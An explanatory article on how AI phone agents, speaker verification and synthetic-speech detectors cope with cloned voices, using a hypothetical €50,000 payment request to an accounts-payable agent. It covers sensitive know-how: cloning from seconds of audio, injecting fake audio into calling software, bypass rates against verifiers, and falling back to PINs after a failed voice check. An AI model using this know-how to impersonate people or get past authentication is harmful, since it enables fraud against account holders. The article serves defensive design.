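# What autonomous agents should trust about a caller's identity when voices can be synthesized

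## Voice, identity and authority on a telephone call

Caller authentication means establishing who is on the other end of a telephone call. Banks, hospitals, employers and help desks usually do it by asking for a date of birth, a password or a code. For most of the telephone's history, a familiar voice also counted as good evidence. Two developments have weakened that evidence. Software can now copy a person's voice from a short recording, and companies have begun to put AI agents on their phone lines. These agents converse with callers and can take actions in other systems, such as making a payment or resetting a password. An agent that makes payments on the strength of a convincing voice will do so for anyone who can produce one, at any hour and on repeated calls.

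In a hypothetical example, a mid-sized company has an AI agent that answers its accounts-payable line and can send payments from the company's bank account. A caller who sounds exactly like the finance director gives the director's name, says that a supplier has changed banks, and asks the agent to pay €50,000 to the new account by the end of the day. The agent now has a request and a claimed identity, which is who the caller says they are before anyone has checked.

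### Four questions

The call raises four questions that are easy to run together:

1. Is this speech synthetic?
2. Does the voice match the finance director's?
3. Is the caller the finance director?
4. May the finance director order this payment?

Two kinds of software try to assess a caller's voice from its sound alone. A detector, also called a countermeasure in the research literature, scores whether speech is genuine or synthetic. Speaker verification compares the voice with an enrolled recording, which the company made earlier when it was sure who was speaking.

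Authentication means establishing that the caller holds a particular account or role, in this case that of the director. Authorization means deciding whether an authenticated party may have a particular action carried out, in this case whether the director may order the payment. The sound of a voice can be evidence for authentication, but it has no bearing on authorization.

The table gives the true answers for six possible callers, which are not necessarily the answers that any software would return.

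| Who is on the line | Synthetic speech? | Voice matches the director's? | Caller is the director? | May order the payment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The director, speaking normally | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on company rules |
| A fraudster using a copy of the director's voice | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A fraudster playing a recording of the director | No | Yes | No | No |
| A fraudster speaking in their own voice | No | No | No | No |
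| The director, who has lost the ability to speak and uses a copy of their own voice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on company rules |
| The director's AI assistant, using a stock voice | Yes | No | No | Only if the director may, and has delegated it |

A fraudster with a recording can defeat a synthetic-speech detector and speaker verification together. Suppose the fraudster has taped the finance director saying "yes, go ahead" in another conversation, and plays the words back when the agent asks for confirmation. There is no synthesis for the detector to find, and the voice matches because it is the director's. An agent can also wrongly reject a legitimate caller because the speech is synthetic, as when the director has lost the ability to speak and uses a synthetic voice. Establishing that speech is genuine is, by itself, almost no evidence of the caller's identity, since nearly everyone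 can produce genuine speech.

Researchers who build these systems also treat detecting fake voices and verifying speakers as separate tasks. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports on the fifth in a series of public contests for software that resists fake voices, which drew 53 teams. One track tested detectors on their own, for uses such as call centres and telephone fraud, where there is often no enrolled recording to compare against. The other tested systems that combine detection with speaker verification. These had to accept genuine speech from the claimed speaker and reject both fakes and genuine speech from anyone else. Even a perfect score would not show that a system could catch the taped "yes, go ahead", because the contest's fakes were all speech that software had generated, converted or doctored.

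Even if the caller really is the director, the company may cap what one person can order alone or require a second person to approve any new payee. A forged letter from the "supplier" may also have fooled the director, in which case every check on the voice and the caller's identity passes and the money still goes to a thief. Banks already treat identity and permission as separate matters when the party asking is software, so knowing whose account an agent is working for does not oblige a bank to pay on its instruction. *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*, published by the payments news site PYMNTS in October 2026, reported that big US banks had all set the same limit within a week: an outside company's AI agent can see a customer's accounts but cannot move money on its own.

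### Making a fake voice and getting it onto the line

There are two main ways to make speech in somebody else's voice. Text-to-speech generates speech from written input, and voice conversion transforms one speaker's voice so that it sounds like another's (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*). The output of either is called a cloned voice when it is meant to sound like a particular person.

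On the €50,000 call, a fraudster using text-to-speech would type the replies or have a language model write them. If a model writes them, no human needs to be on the line, and one person can run many calls at once. A fraudster using voice conversion would speak while software changed the sound of their voice, so the timing, the interruptions and the answers to unexpected questions would come from a live person.

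The fake voice also has to reach the agent. A crude way is to play it from a loudspeaker next to a telephone, whose microphone also picks up the room's echo and any distortion from the loudspeaker. A cleaner way is to feed the audio directly into calling software on a computer, which usually accepts any digital audio stream in place of a microphone. This avoids both the echo and the loudspeaker distortion.

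The distinction matters because some defences work against only one kind of attack. Software that checks for traces of a loudspeaker may detect played audio, but injected audio has no such traces. A bank's own app can at least try to check that the sound came from the phone's real microphone. An agent on an ordinary telephone line cannot, because it receives only what the network delivers, and the network does not verify the caller's equipment.

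### How little recorded speech a clone needs

The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of speech models that can copy a voice from about three seconds of audio, so a voicemail greeting is long enough. The Qwen Team, part of the Chinese company Alibaba, released the models in January 2026 under a licence that lets anyone use them. The software reduces the clip to a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice, and then generates new speech to fit that description. A short clip is enough because the software does no training on the target person. The models cover ten languages, and the smallest can start producing sound about 97 milliseconds after a request, well within the pause that people leave between turns in a conversation. A fake voice can therefore answer questions during a call, instead of only playing a recording prepared in advance.

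Three seconds is a minimum, and doesn't show how much a clone improves with more speech. Other systems are trained on the target's voice. In the comparison by Hong and colleagues, GPT-SoVITS, a free text-to-speech system, needs between half a minute and two minutes of speech and about ten minutes of training. RVC, a free voice conversion system, needs ten to thirty minutes of speech and about two hours of training. Commercial services in the same comparison cost from $0.73 to $645 per voice. None of this is much of an obstacle if the target has given a conference talk or appeared on a podcast. Clones that the researchers trained on twenty minutes of speech per person passed a speaker verification system 43% to 83% of the time, depending on the software.

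Voice cloning can now also run on ordinary consumer devices. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloning model that the US company Zyphra released in November 2026 with openly available weights and code. It generates speech in real time, with the first sound arriving in under 0.8 seconds on a Pixel 9 phone and under 0.45 seconds on a MacBook Air laptop.

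In their report, the team also tested how closely cloned voices match real speakers. They used an automatic measure of how alike two voices sound, on a scale from 0 to 100, across 55 sets of recordings in up to 35 languages. The real speakers' own recordings scored 73.8 on average and the clones scored 81.2, so by this measure the clones matched the speakers more closely than the speakers' own recordings did.

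There are two reasons to be cautious about that result. Zyphra had used the same similarity measure to pick and reward outputs in the last stage of training, so the model was partly trained for this test. This explains only a little of the gap, since the average was already 79.8 before that stage. More importantly, the clones' lead came from clean recordings of people reading aloud, where they scored 83.4 against the real speakers' 70.7. On speech recorded in everyday conditions, which is presumably closer to a telephone call, the real speakers were slightly ahead, at 79.3 against 77.3. But a two-point difference in averages is very little to base a decision on, and a rule such as "accept the caller if the voice is about as close to the enrolled recording as the director's usually is" would probably let in a great many clones.

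A company that sells voice cloning over the internet can demand proof of consent, keep logs and close accounts. Because the model is open, a fraudster can avoid these controls by running it on their own laptop. The fraudster also loses little by not using a commercial service. On a four-language subset of the same test, ZONOS3-Mini scored 83.1 on clean speech and 77.5 on everyday speech, compared with 85.0 and 76.4 for Sonic 3.6, a commercial system from Cartesia.

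Passing the call to a human employee who knows the director's voice doesn't help much either. Wang and colleagues write that human listeners can no longer tell the best synthetic speech from real speech.

### Agents that already act on spoken requests

Companies already run most of the parts of the €50,000 call, though mostly in separate products.

Some banks let customers pay by speaking. Customers of the UK digital bank Zopa can send money to friends and settle invoices by AI voice, according to *Zopa moves into AI voice banking services* (Tech.eu, September 2026). Zopa says the AI is in a tab of its app and gives sample requests such as moving £50 to a holiday pot or setting up a regular payment to a running club. The same month, the Indian state-owned lender Bank of Baroda launched an app that lets users start and complete payments by voice command, according to *BoB’s new mobile app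 to help customers make payments using voice commands* (The Pioneer, 2026). Other banks offer assistants that don't make payments. NatWest's voice-and-text assistant lets customers ask about past transactions and spending patterns and get guidance (Faridi, *NatWest And Nvidia Enhance AI Spending Tools To Improve UX*, 2026). If a fraudster got through to it, the customer would lose privacy rather than money.

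Identity is much easier to establish when a customer speaks to a banking app than it was in the €50,000 call. The customer has normally logged in on their own phone before speaking, so the login authenticates them and the speech only has to convey what they want. A telephone call to a company's agent comes with no login. If the agent treats the voice as the login, it relies on the voice to prove who is calling, which the app never had to do.

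Companies are also putting their own agents on phone lines. In July 2026 OpenAI introduced a product for companies deploying voice and chat agents in customer support and outbound sales, as PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Unveils Product to Hone AI Voice and Chat Agents* (2026). Two days later, PYMNTS's *Voice AI Turns the B2B Back Office Into a Conversation* (2026) named the product as Presence and said that businesses were already using it. The article suggested that voice agents could take over work in accounts payable, the department where the invented agent works. One spoken instruction might have an agent investigate a problem, contact a supplier and route an approval. The obstacles it listed included old accounting systems, approval requirements and audit obligations, and 71% of executives at large companies named their organization's readiness, rather than the technology, as the main constraint.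 None of these reports describes an agent that sends a large sum to a new account on the strength of a phone request. Approval requirements make automation harder, but they are also one of the few requirements in the €50,000 call that a cloned voice does not help to satisfy.

Since at least November 2026, paying subscribers to Grok Bot have been able to have an AI telephone businesses for them. PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) describes a service that works through phone menus, waits on hold, negotiates bills and books appointments, calling from temporary numbers. Under its terms, the subscriber stays legally responsible for the call. This is the AI assistant from the table. A company whose agent hung up on every synthetic voice would hang up on some calls made for real customers, and it could not identify those calls by their temporary numbers.

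## How speaker verification works and why cloned voices pass it

Speaker verification begins with enrollment, when the company records a caller's speech and makes a voiceprint from it. Until May 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, offered a caller-verification product called Voice ID that followed a typical procedure. According to AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer*, an employee first confirmed a new caller's identity by existing means, such as the mother's maiden name or a code sent by text message. The software then collected 30 seconds of speech, not counting silences, for the voiceprint. On later calls it needed ten seconds of speech by default, which the caller could supply by answering ordinary questions such as "what are you calling about?"

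A voiceprint is no more reliable than the identity check done before enrollment. A fraudster who knows the maiden name and calls before the director has enrolled can enroll their own voice under the director's name. The software would then accept the fraudster and reject the director.

### From speech to a score

In current systems, the voiceprint is usually an embedding, a list of numbers like the one cloning software makes from a short clip. A neural network produces a list of the same length for every recording, however long the recording is. In *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained several such networks on recordings of 5,994 people, and most of their designs produced lists of 192 numbers. The training data showed only which recordings came from the same person. The networks learned to give similar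 lists to recordings of one person and different lists to recordings of different people, regardless of what was said.

To compare two embeddings, systems commonly use cosine similarity. Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification*, give the standard formula:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

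Here a is the enrolled embedding, b is the embedding of the new speech, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The score lies between −1 and 1, and it is 1 when one embedding is a positive multiple of the other.

Suppose an embedding has four numbers instead of 192, and the director's enrolled embedding is (4, 2, 2, 1). On today's call, the director's speech gives (2, 4, 1, 2). The top of the formula is 4×2 + 2×4 + 2×1 + 1×2 = 20. Both vectors have length 5, so the bottom is 5×5 = 25 and the similarity is 0.80. The system accepts any caller who reaches the company's threshold of 0.60.

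| Caller (invented figures) | Embedding | Similarity to enrolled voice | Result at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The director | (2, 4, 1, 2) | 20 / 25 = 0.80 | Accept |
| A stranger | (2, −4, 2, 1) | 5 / 25 = 0.20 | Reject |
| A clone of the director's voice | (1, 4, 2, 2) | 18 / 25 = 0.72 | Accept |

A higher threshold rejects more clones but also more genuine callers. Raising it to 0.75 would stop this clone, but it would also reject the director on a day when a cold or a bad line lowered the director's own score to 0.70.

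AWS used its own scale, with a default threshold of 90. AWS's *Check Voice ID* lists three possible results: authenticated, not authenticated, and inconclusive, which usually meant that the caller had not spoken for long enough. The manual defines "authenticated" as meaning that the software has verified the caller's identity, but the condition it gives is a score at or above the threshold. An agent that receives only the word "authenticated" could easily mistake a match for proof of identity. The product had a separate check for recordings and synthetic speech, but it ran only if the company had switched on fraud detection, so a company using voice authentication alone got a match result with no warning about fakes.

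### Why error rates for strangers don't apply to clones

A system's false match rate, also called its false acceptance rate, is the share of wrong speakers that it accepts. At a rate of 0.01%, it accepts one stranger in 10,000. Testers measure this rate by comparing enrolled voices with the ordinary speech of other people, who aren't trying to sound like anyone else, so any resemblance is due to chance. A fraudster with cloning software starts from the director's own speech and copies it deliberately. The false match rate therefore doesn't measure how often a cloned voice will pass.

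Kurnaz and colleagues therefore treat genuine speech from the wrong person and fake speech as separate classes, each with its own error rate. They also point out that researchers label speech as "same speaker" or "different speaker" regardless of whether a human or a machine produced it. By that definition, a verifier that accepts a good clone has not made a mistake, because the voice matches.

A system can have a much higher error rate against fakes than against strangers, even when it includes a fake-speech detector. Kurnaz and colleagues used recordings from the ASVspoof 5 contest to test a system that averaged the scores of a speaker verifier and a detector. Its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally common, was 2.2% against strangers and 26.8% against fakes. Their best design, which used a stronger detector, lowered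 the rate for fakes to 7.6%.

Verifiers that are better at rejecting strangers also resist fakes somewhat better, even without training for it. *To what extent can ASV systems naturally defend against spoofing attacks?* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested eight verifiers from different generations against 29 older speech generators from contests in 2015 and 2019. The equal error rate on strangers fell from 13.00% for the weakest verifier to 0.60% for the strongest, and the rate on fakes fell from 36.71% to 11.16%. The recordings of strangers and the fakes came from different collections, so the exact ratio between the two rates means little. More worryingly, newer speech generators fooled the verifiers more often. A comparatively simple method, which joins snippets of the target's real recordings, produced some of the hardest fakes to reject.

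### Cloning developers optimize the verifier's own score

Developers of cloning software need to measure how close a clone is to the original voice. Human listeners are expensive, so developers usually use a speaker verification model to compute the cosine similarity between the two, as Chen and colleagues describe. *Prompt-Consistency Inference for Zero-Shot Flow-Matching Text-to-Speech Models* (2026), for example, scores its clones with a verifier built on ECAPA-TDNN, one of the most widely used network designs for speaker verification. A developer who improves this score has made a clone that is better at passing at least one verifier, even if nobody intended fraud.

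Some developers also use the score in training, as Zyphra did with ZONOS3-Mini. *AuK Technical Report* (2026) describes a speech generator trained with an off-the-shelf verification model, which computes embeddings for each candidate and for a recording of the target. Training rewards the cosine similarity between the two embeddings, which makes high-scoring speech more likely. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) describes a reward that combines speaker similarity with intelligibility and sound quality.

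Clones can then score higher than genuine recordings, as ZONOS3-Mini's did on clean speech. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* reports an English test in which genuine recordings had an average similarity of 0.734 to another recording of the same speaker, while the model's clones averaged 0.762. In Chinese, the figures were 0.755 and 0.792. Six of the ten cloning systems with English scores in the paper's comparison scored higher than the genuine recordings.

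A fraudster also doesn't need to know which verifier a bank uses. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) trained a speech generator to raise its similarity score under one verification model, and its score also rose under a second model that wasn't used in the training. The paper takes this as a sign that the generator had become better at copying voices and had not just found a quirk in the first model.

These scores probably overstate a little how well clones would work in real fraud. The tests compare each clone with the clip the software copied, so the clone may reproduce the speaker's mood or the sound of the room along with the voice. A bank would compare it with an enrollment recording, which the fraudster normally doesn't have. But genuine callers also have to match a recording made on a different day, and often on a different phone.

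A high score doesn't mean that a person would think the caller sounds like the director, because verifiers and people compare voices quite differently. Chen and colleagues compared their models' scores with the ratings of 13 listeners, who had judged how alike pairs of different speakers sounded. For models trained in the most common way, the rank correlation between scores and ratings was only 0.08 to 0.30, where 1 would mean that both put the pairs in the same order and 0 that the orders were unrelated. The scores of models with fewer verification errors did not match the ratings any better. An employee who later listens to the recording of a call may therefore notice an oddness in the voice that had no effect on the score, or miss a difference that lowered it.

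### Three cloning systems against one verifier

Hong and colleagues ran the most direct recent test of cloned voices against a verifier. They chose 50 Mandarin speakers, 25 men and 25 women, from AISHELL-3, a public collection made for building speech generators. They trained three free cloning systems on 20 minutes of genuine speech from each person. Each system then generated 20 minutes of fake speech per person, for a total of 1,000 minutes per system. They set the verifier's threshold for a false acceptance rate of 0.01%.

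| Cloning system | Type | Clones accepted | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 | Text-to-speech | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| GPT-SoVITS | Text-to-speech | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| RVC | Voice conversion | 43.1% | 0.558 |

Even the least successful system, which used voice conversion, got through about 4,300 times as often as the threshold was meant to allow for strangers. Jung and colleagues also found that their verifiers rejected converted voices more often than text-to-speech, possibly because conversion leaves some of the fraudster's own voice in the result. Three systems are too few to confirm this.

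The averages also suggest that a stricter threshold would not have helped much. Slightly more than half of the GPT-SoVITS clones passed, with an average score of 0.598, as did slightly less than half of the RVC clones, with an average of 0.558. If the scores were spread fairly evenly around those averages, the threshold was between 0.56 and 0.60. Two genuine recordings of one person typically score 0.6 to 0.8, according to Hong and colleagues. With a threshold of 0.68, about half of the Bert-VITS2 clones would still have passed, and many genuine callers would have failed.

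A fraudster can also call back. If every RVC attempt had an independent 43.1% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 82% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because some people's voices are presumably harder to clone, so a clone that fails once is more likely to fail again.

The researchers tested cloned voices against an ECAPA-TDNN network that they trained themselves on VoxCeleb, a public collection of celebrities' speech from YouTube. This doesn't establish the claim in the paper's abstract that cloned voices can easily bypass commercial speaker verification systems. A bank's product might use a better network, or one trained on speech more like its customers'. The bank might also run a detector for synthetic speech, though the one that Hong and colleagues tested did far worse on synthesis methods that weren't in its training data. So the bypass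 rates are good evidence about a standard kind of verifier used alone, but only a rough guide to any particular bank's system.

The paper also doesn't report how often the verifier rejected genuine speakers at the chosen threshold, so we can't tell whether a business such as a bank could have used that setting. It doesn't give the number of attempts in the bypass test or include a test of the clones over a telephone line. The results also don't show how well clones made from three seconds of speech would perform.

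### Tests of banks' own systems

Public tests of the systems that banks use are few and small. No public test from 2025 or 2026 seems to give a success rate against a named bank's or supplier's product. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) refers to independent security audits in which easily available cloning tools got past banks' voice checks, but it doesn't report how many attempts the auditors made or how many succeeded.

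The other evidence comes mostly from journalists who broke into their own accounts. In 2023 the Vice reporter Joseph Cox got through Lloyds Bank's voice check with a clone of his own voice, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. He made the clone by uploading five minutes of his speech to a free ElevenLabs service, and had to adjust the result before it worked. He could then see his balances and recent transactions. The Wall Street Journal reported a similar success the same year, according to American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*.

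In *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, Vahl describes a later attempt for the BBC on her own accounts at Santander and Halifax. An expert cloned her voice from a radio interview. Both banks let her in when she played the clone saying "my voice is my password", first through studio speakers and later through an ordinary iPad. Because the phrase was always the same, she could prepare the clip in advance and didn't need software that could hold a conversation.

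However, she was calling from the phone number the bank had on file, so a criminal would also have needed her unlocked phone. Santander replied that it had seen no fraud from its use of voice ID and that it made further checks depending on what a customer asked for. Both banks said voice ID was more secure than asking customers for things they know, such as a password. That may well be true even if voice ID is weak.

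These stories show that the attack can work on real systems. They don't show how often it works, because a reporter whose clone failed would have had much less reason to publish. The reporters also tested their own accounts, so they had the account holder's phone and voice to work with, which a criminal would not.

Two large suppliers have left the market. Amazon stopped taking new customers for Voice ID in May 2025, a year before it ended support, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* (2025). A volunteer moderator on Microsoft's help site told a customer that the company planned to retire its speaker recognition service in September 2025 (Bedhiafi, 2025). Simon Marchand, a fraud consultant quoted by Biometric Update, blamed Amazon's handling of its service, including too little investment, so these exits don't prove that clones had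 beaten the products.

A company that keeps voice verification should at least hide the verifier's similarity scores from callers. Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Scores Know Bob's Voice* that access to these scores makes impersonation much easier, even for someone with no recording of the target. An agent should never tell a caller how close the match was, and the company should keep the score out of anything it sends to the caller's device.

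The agent's response to a failed match also matters. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* notes that when a system locks out genuine customers, it typically falls back on PINs, security questions or a conversation with an employee. A fraudster with a poor clone but a stolen PIN can then fail the voice check on purpose and use the PIN instead.

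## How detectors of synthetic speech work and how they are scored

Speaker verification only compares voices, so a company needs a detector to check whether software produced the speech. On the €50,000 call, the detector would take a few seconds of the caller's speech and return one number. By the usual convention, a higher number means the speech is more likely to be genuine.

Most detectors have two parts. A front end turns the recording into numbers that describe the sound, and a classifier turns those numbers into the score.

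### The front end

The oldest front ends compute spectral features. They cut the recording into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds and measure how much energy each slice has at different frequencies. A mel spectrogram spaces its frequency bands roughly as human hearing does, with more detail at low frequencies. Linear frequency cepstral coefficients (LFCCs) start from evenly spaced bands, so they keep more detail at high frequencies, where synthesis can leave traces that people barely hear.

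Energy measurements leave out phase, which is how the sound waves at different frequencies line up in time. A generator can get the energy right but the phase wrong. In *STC Anti-spoofing Systems for the ASVspoof 2015 Challenge*, Novoselov, Kozlov and colleagues (2015) found that phase features contributed substantially to their detectors.

Other detectors take the raw waveform as input and learn their own measurements from it. This keeps information that fixed measurements would discard, but the network must learn which patterns matter using only the training recordings.

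The best recent detectors start from a pretrained speech model, such as wav2vec 2.0, its multilingual relative XLS-R, or WavLM. Developers train these models on large collections of unlabeled genuine speech, typically by hiding parts of each recording and having the model predict them. The models learn to represent how real speech unfolds, which probably helps a classifier detect speech that unfolds differently. The version of wav2vec 2.0 used in *USTC-KXDIGIT System Description for ASVspoof5 Challenge* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) produces 1,024 numbers for every 20 milliseconds of sound.

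According to *Exploring WavLM Back-ends for Speech Spoofing and Deepfake Detection* (Stourbe, Miara and colleagues, 2024), the low and middle layers of a pretrained model carry most of the information about the sound and the speaker, while the top layers are most useful for recognizing words. One of the paper's detectors therefore learns how much weight to give each layer.

Pretraining uses only genuine speech, so a pretrained model needs further training on fakes. When Stourbe and colleagues trained only the classifier and left the pretrained model, WavLM, unchanged, the equal error rate was 8.8%. When they trained both together on the same data, it fell to 3.4%.

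### AASIST as a worked case

*AASIST* (Jung, Heo and colleagues, 2021) introduced what is now one of the most widely used classifiers. Its design is based on the observation that traces of synthesis can lie in the frequencies or in the timing, depending on how the software made the speech. For example, a vocoder, which turns a generator's internal description of speech into sound, may leave an odd pattern in one frequency band, while software that joins snippets of real recordings may leave abrupt changes at the joins.

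The original version works on the raw waveform:

1. It takes about four seconds of audio. If the clip is shorter, the software typically repeats it to fill the time, so a quick "yes, go ahead" would go in several times over.
2. Seventy filters split the sound into frequency bands. A neural network then produces a map of frequency against time, which shows where it has found patterns that it learned in training.
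3. AASIST builds two graphs, or sets of connected points. In one, each point stands for a frequency band and holds the strongest response in that band at any time. In the other, each point stands for a moment and holds the strongest response at any frequency.
4. It calculates how relevant each point is to every other point in the same graph and lets them exchange information accordingly. It then drops the half of the frequency points and the 30% of the time points that score lowest.
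5. It connects the two graphs, so that it can pick up a trace that appears in a particular band at a particular moment. Two parallel branches do this, and AASIST keeps the larger of their values at each position. The aim is for the branches to specialize in different traces.
6. An extra point, called the stack node, gathers information from all the others. AASIST combines it with the maximum and the average of the remaining points, and outputs one number for "genuine" and one for "fake". Subtracting the second from the first gives the score.

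Developers now usually replace the filters with a pretrained model. On the recordings from the ASVspoof 5 contest, the organizers' AASIST detector, which worked on the raw waveform, had an equal error rate of 29.1%. Firc, Staněk and colleagues (2026), in *SpAArSIST*, got 4.5% with the pretrained model XLS-R as the front end. They also trained differently, so the front end may not explain the whole improvement.

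The classifier seems to matter much less. When Firc and colleagues replaced AASIST with a plain average of XLS-R's output, the error rate rose only to 4.7%. They also noticed that common public versions of AASIST use a setting that makes the stack node's weights almost equal, so the node is close to a plain average.

### Training on real and fake speech

Detectors learn from recordings labeled "genuine" or "fake". The ASVspoof 5 organizers took genuine speech from audiobooks that volunteers recorded at home and had speech synthesis experts make the fakes, so they knew which was which. The training set has 18,797 genuine recordings and 163,560 fakes from eight generators. With almost nine fakes for every genuine recording, a network could be right most of the time by labeling everything fake. Stourbe and colleagues therefore counted an error on genuine speech nine times as heavily as an error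 on a fake.

The labels don't show which differences between genuine and fake recordings matter. If the genuine recordings begin with a short silence and the fakes don't, the network can learn to rely on the silence. It will then do well on a test with the same flaw but badly on a real call. Wang and colleagues report that some earlier ASVspoof collections had such flaws. For the fifth contest, they reduced the differences between genuine and fake recordings in silence, length and peak volume.

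Developers also train detectors on altered copies of the recordings, which is called data augmentation, but the results depend on the kind of alteration. Stourbe and colleagues added background noise and simulated echo, which cut the equal error rate of their fine-tuned WavLM detector from 6.4% to 3.4% on recordings they had set aside. Adding MP3 and Ogg compression lowered it to 2.2%. But when they replaced the noise and echo with RawBoost, which distorts the signal in other ways, the error rate was 28.9%.

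Chen and colleagues also augmented their training data with fakes made by passing genuine training recordings through several vocoders. Each fake has the same words and speaker as its original. This pushes the detector to rely on the traces the vocoder leaves, since little else differs between the two versions.

Neural codecs, which compress audio with a neural network, leave traces in genuine speech similar to a vocoder's. Wang and colleagues warn that such traces may therefore no longer be a reliable sign of a fake, and suggest that software for cleaning up speech might have the same effect. A detector could then misclassify a finance director's real voice as synthetic because their headset uses an AI noise filter.

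The best contest entries were mostly ensembles, which combine the scores of several detectors that make different mistakes. Stourbe and colleagues combined three detectors with equal error rates of 1.8%, 1.9% and 2.2% into one with a rate of 1.1%. Chen and colleagues describe a combination of twelve: four that joined wav2vec 2.0 to AASIST, four that joined it to another classifier, Res2Net, and four that gave Res2Net both wav2vec 2.0's output and LFCCs. They added LFCCs because wav2vec 2.0 can miss some features of pronunciation and hearing.

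A single score fused from several detectors doesn't show which one flagged a recording. *From Scores to Evidence* (2026) describes a system that keeps several kinds of evidence separate until a late calibration step. On 4,080 ASVspoof 5 recordings, it did better than a fixed formula for merging the evidence, and a reviewer could still see each component.

### Combining a detector with speaker verification

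A detector of synthetic speech isn't designed to flag a fraudster who speaks in their own voice, so a company that identifies callers by voice also needs speaker verification. Each attempt to get through the combined system is called a trial, and there are three kinds: genuine speech from the right person, genuine speech from another person, and fake speech, whoever it sounds like. The system should accept only the first.

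The simplest way to combine speaker verification with a synthetic speech detector is to reject the caller if either one does. The two can run in sequence, as in Chen and colleagues' system, which verifies the speaker first. If the voice doesn't match, the caller gets the lowest possible score. Otherwise, the detector's score becomes the final score.

Another way is to merge the two scores. This works properly only if they are on a common scale, usually the log-likelihood ratio. A detector's log-likelihood ratio is the natural logarithm of how likely the evidence is if the speech is genuine, divided by how likely it is if the speech is fake. A value of 0 means the evidence is equally likely either way, 2.3 means it is about ten times as likely if the speech is genuine, and −2.3 means it is about ten times as likely if the speech is fake.

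Many systems simply average the two scores. The trouble is that a very good voice match can then outweigh a warning from the detector. Kurnaz and colleagues recommend a different formula, which follows from the theory of decisions with three kinds of trial:

combined score = −log[(1 − ρ) × e^(−speaker score) + ρ × e^(−detector score)]

Here ρ is the assumed share of fakes among the callers the system should reject. The table uses invented scores, a ρ of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.

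| Caller | Speaker score | Detector score | Average | Combined by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The director | 3 | 3 | 3.0, accept | 3.0, accept |
| A stranger | −4 | 5 | 0.5, accept | −3.3, reject |
| A clone of the director | 6 | −2 | 2.0, accept | −1.3, reject |

The formula gives a result close to the lower of the two scores, so a caller has to do well on both. In ASVspoof 5, the second-place entry among those that combined the two tasks using outside data took the lower score, which had a similar effect.

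Developers can also train one network to detect synthetic speech and verify the speaker, with a single score for both. Kurnaz and colleagues point out that if such a network accepts a fake, nobody can easily tell whether it missed the signs of synthesis or misjudged the speaker. Separate scores are more useful to a company that has to investigate a fraud or explain to the real director why the agent turned them away.

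### Error rates and costs

Researchers who study detectors treat genuine speech as the thing to find. A "miss" therefore means rejecting genuine speech, rather than failing to notice a fake, and a "false alarm" means accepting a fake.

P_miss is the share of genuine recordings that the detector rejects, and P_fa is the share of fakes that it accepts. Raising the threshold increases P_miss and lowers P_fa. The equal error rate (EER) is their value at the threshold where they are equal, and it conveniently summarizes how well a detector separates real from fake. But it gives both errors equal weight, and testers can find that threshold only because they know which recordings are fake.

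ASVspoof 5 therefore ranked detectors by a detection cost function (DCF):

DCF = β × P_miss + P_fa

β = C_miss × (1 − π) / (C_fa × π)

C_miss is the penalty for rejecting a genuine recording, C_fa is the penalty for accepting a fake, and π is the assumed share of fakes. Wang and colleagues set C_miss to 1, C_fa to 10 and π to 5%, which gives β = 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9. The penalty for accepting a fake is ten times as large, but genuine speech is assumed to be nineteen times as common, so the miss rate gets almost twice the weight of the false-acceptance rate. A company whose agent makes €50,000 payments would need to choose its own figures.

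Suppose a detector has these error rates at three thresholds:

| Threshold (invented figures) | P_miss | P_fa | DCF with β = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 7% | 0.108 |
| Middle | 4% | 4% | 0.116 |
| High | 10% | 1% | 0.200 |

The EER is 4%, but the low threshold gives the lowest DCF. A detector that accepts everything has a P_miss of 0 and a P_fa of 1, so its DCF is 1. One that rejects everything has a DCF of 1.9. A detector with a DCF of 1 or more is therefore no better than having no detector.

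The minimum DCF is the lowest cost that any threshold would give, and finding that threshold again requires knowing the right answers. The actual DCF is the cost at a threshold the tester fixed beforehand. It is much closer to what a company with an agent on the phone would face, because the company must pick a threshold before the call and usually won't learn until later, if ever, whether the voice was synthetic.

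If the scores are true log-likelihood ratios, the costs determine the best threshold. Accepting is worthwhile when its expected cost is lower than that of rejecting:

C_fa × π × (likelihood if fake) < C_miss × (1 − π) × (likelihood if genuine)

Dividing and taking logarithms shows that the detector should accept a recording if its score is above −log β. The contest's β is 1.9, so the threshold is −0.64. It is below zero because the contest assumes that fakes are rare, so the detector should accept some recordings that look slightly more fake than real.

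A further measure, C_llr, tests whether the scores deserve to be read as log-likelihood ratios at all, without committing to particular costs:

C_llr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + e^(−s)) over genuine speech + average of log₂(1 + e^s) over fakes]

Here s is the score. A lower C_llr is better, and a detector that always returns 0, and so gives no information, has a C_llr of 1. The formula penalizes confident errors more heavily: a fake that scores 0.5 contributes a term of 1.4 to the average for fakes, while a fake that scores 5 contributes 7.2.

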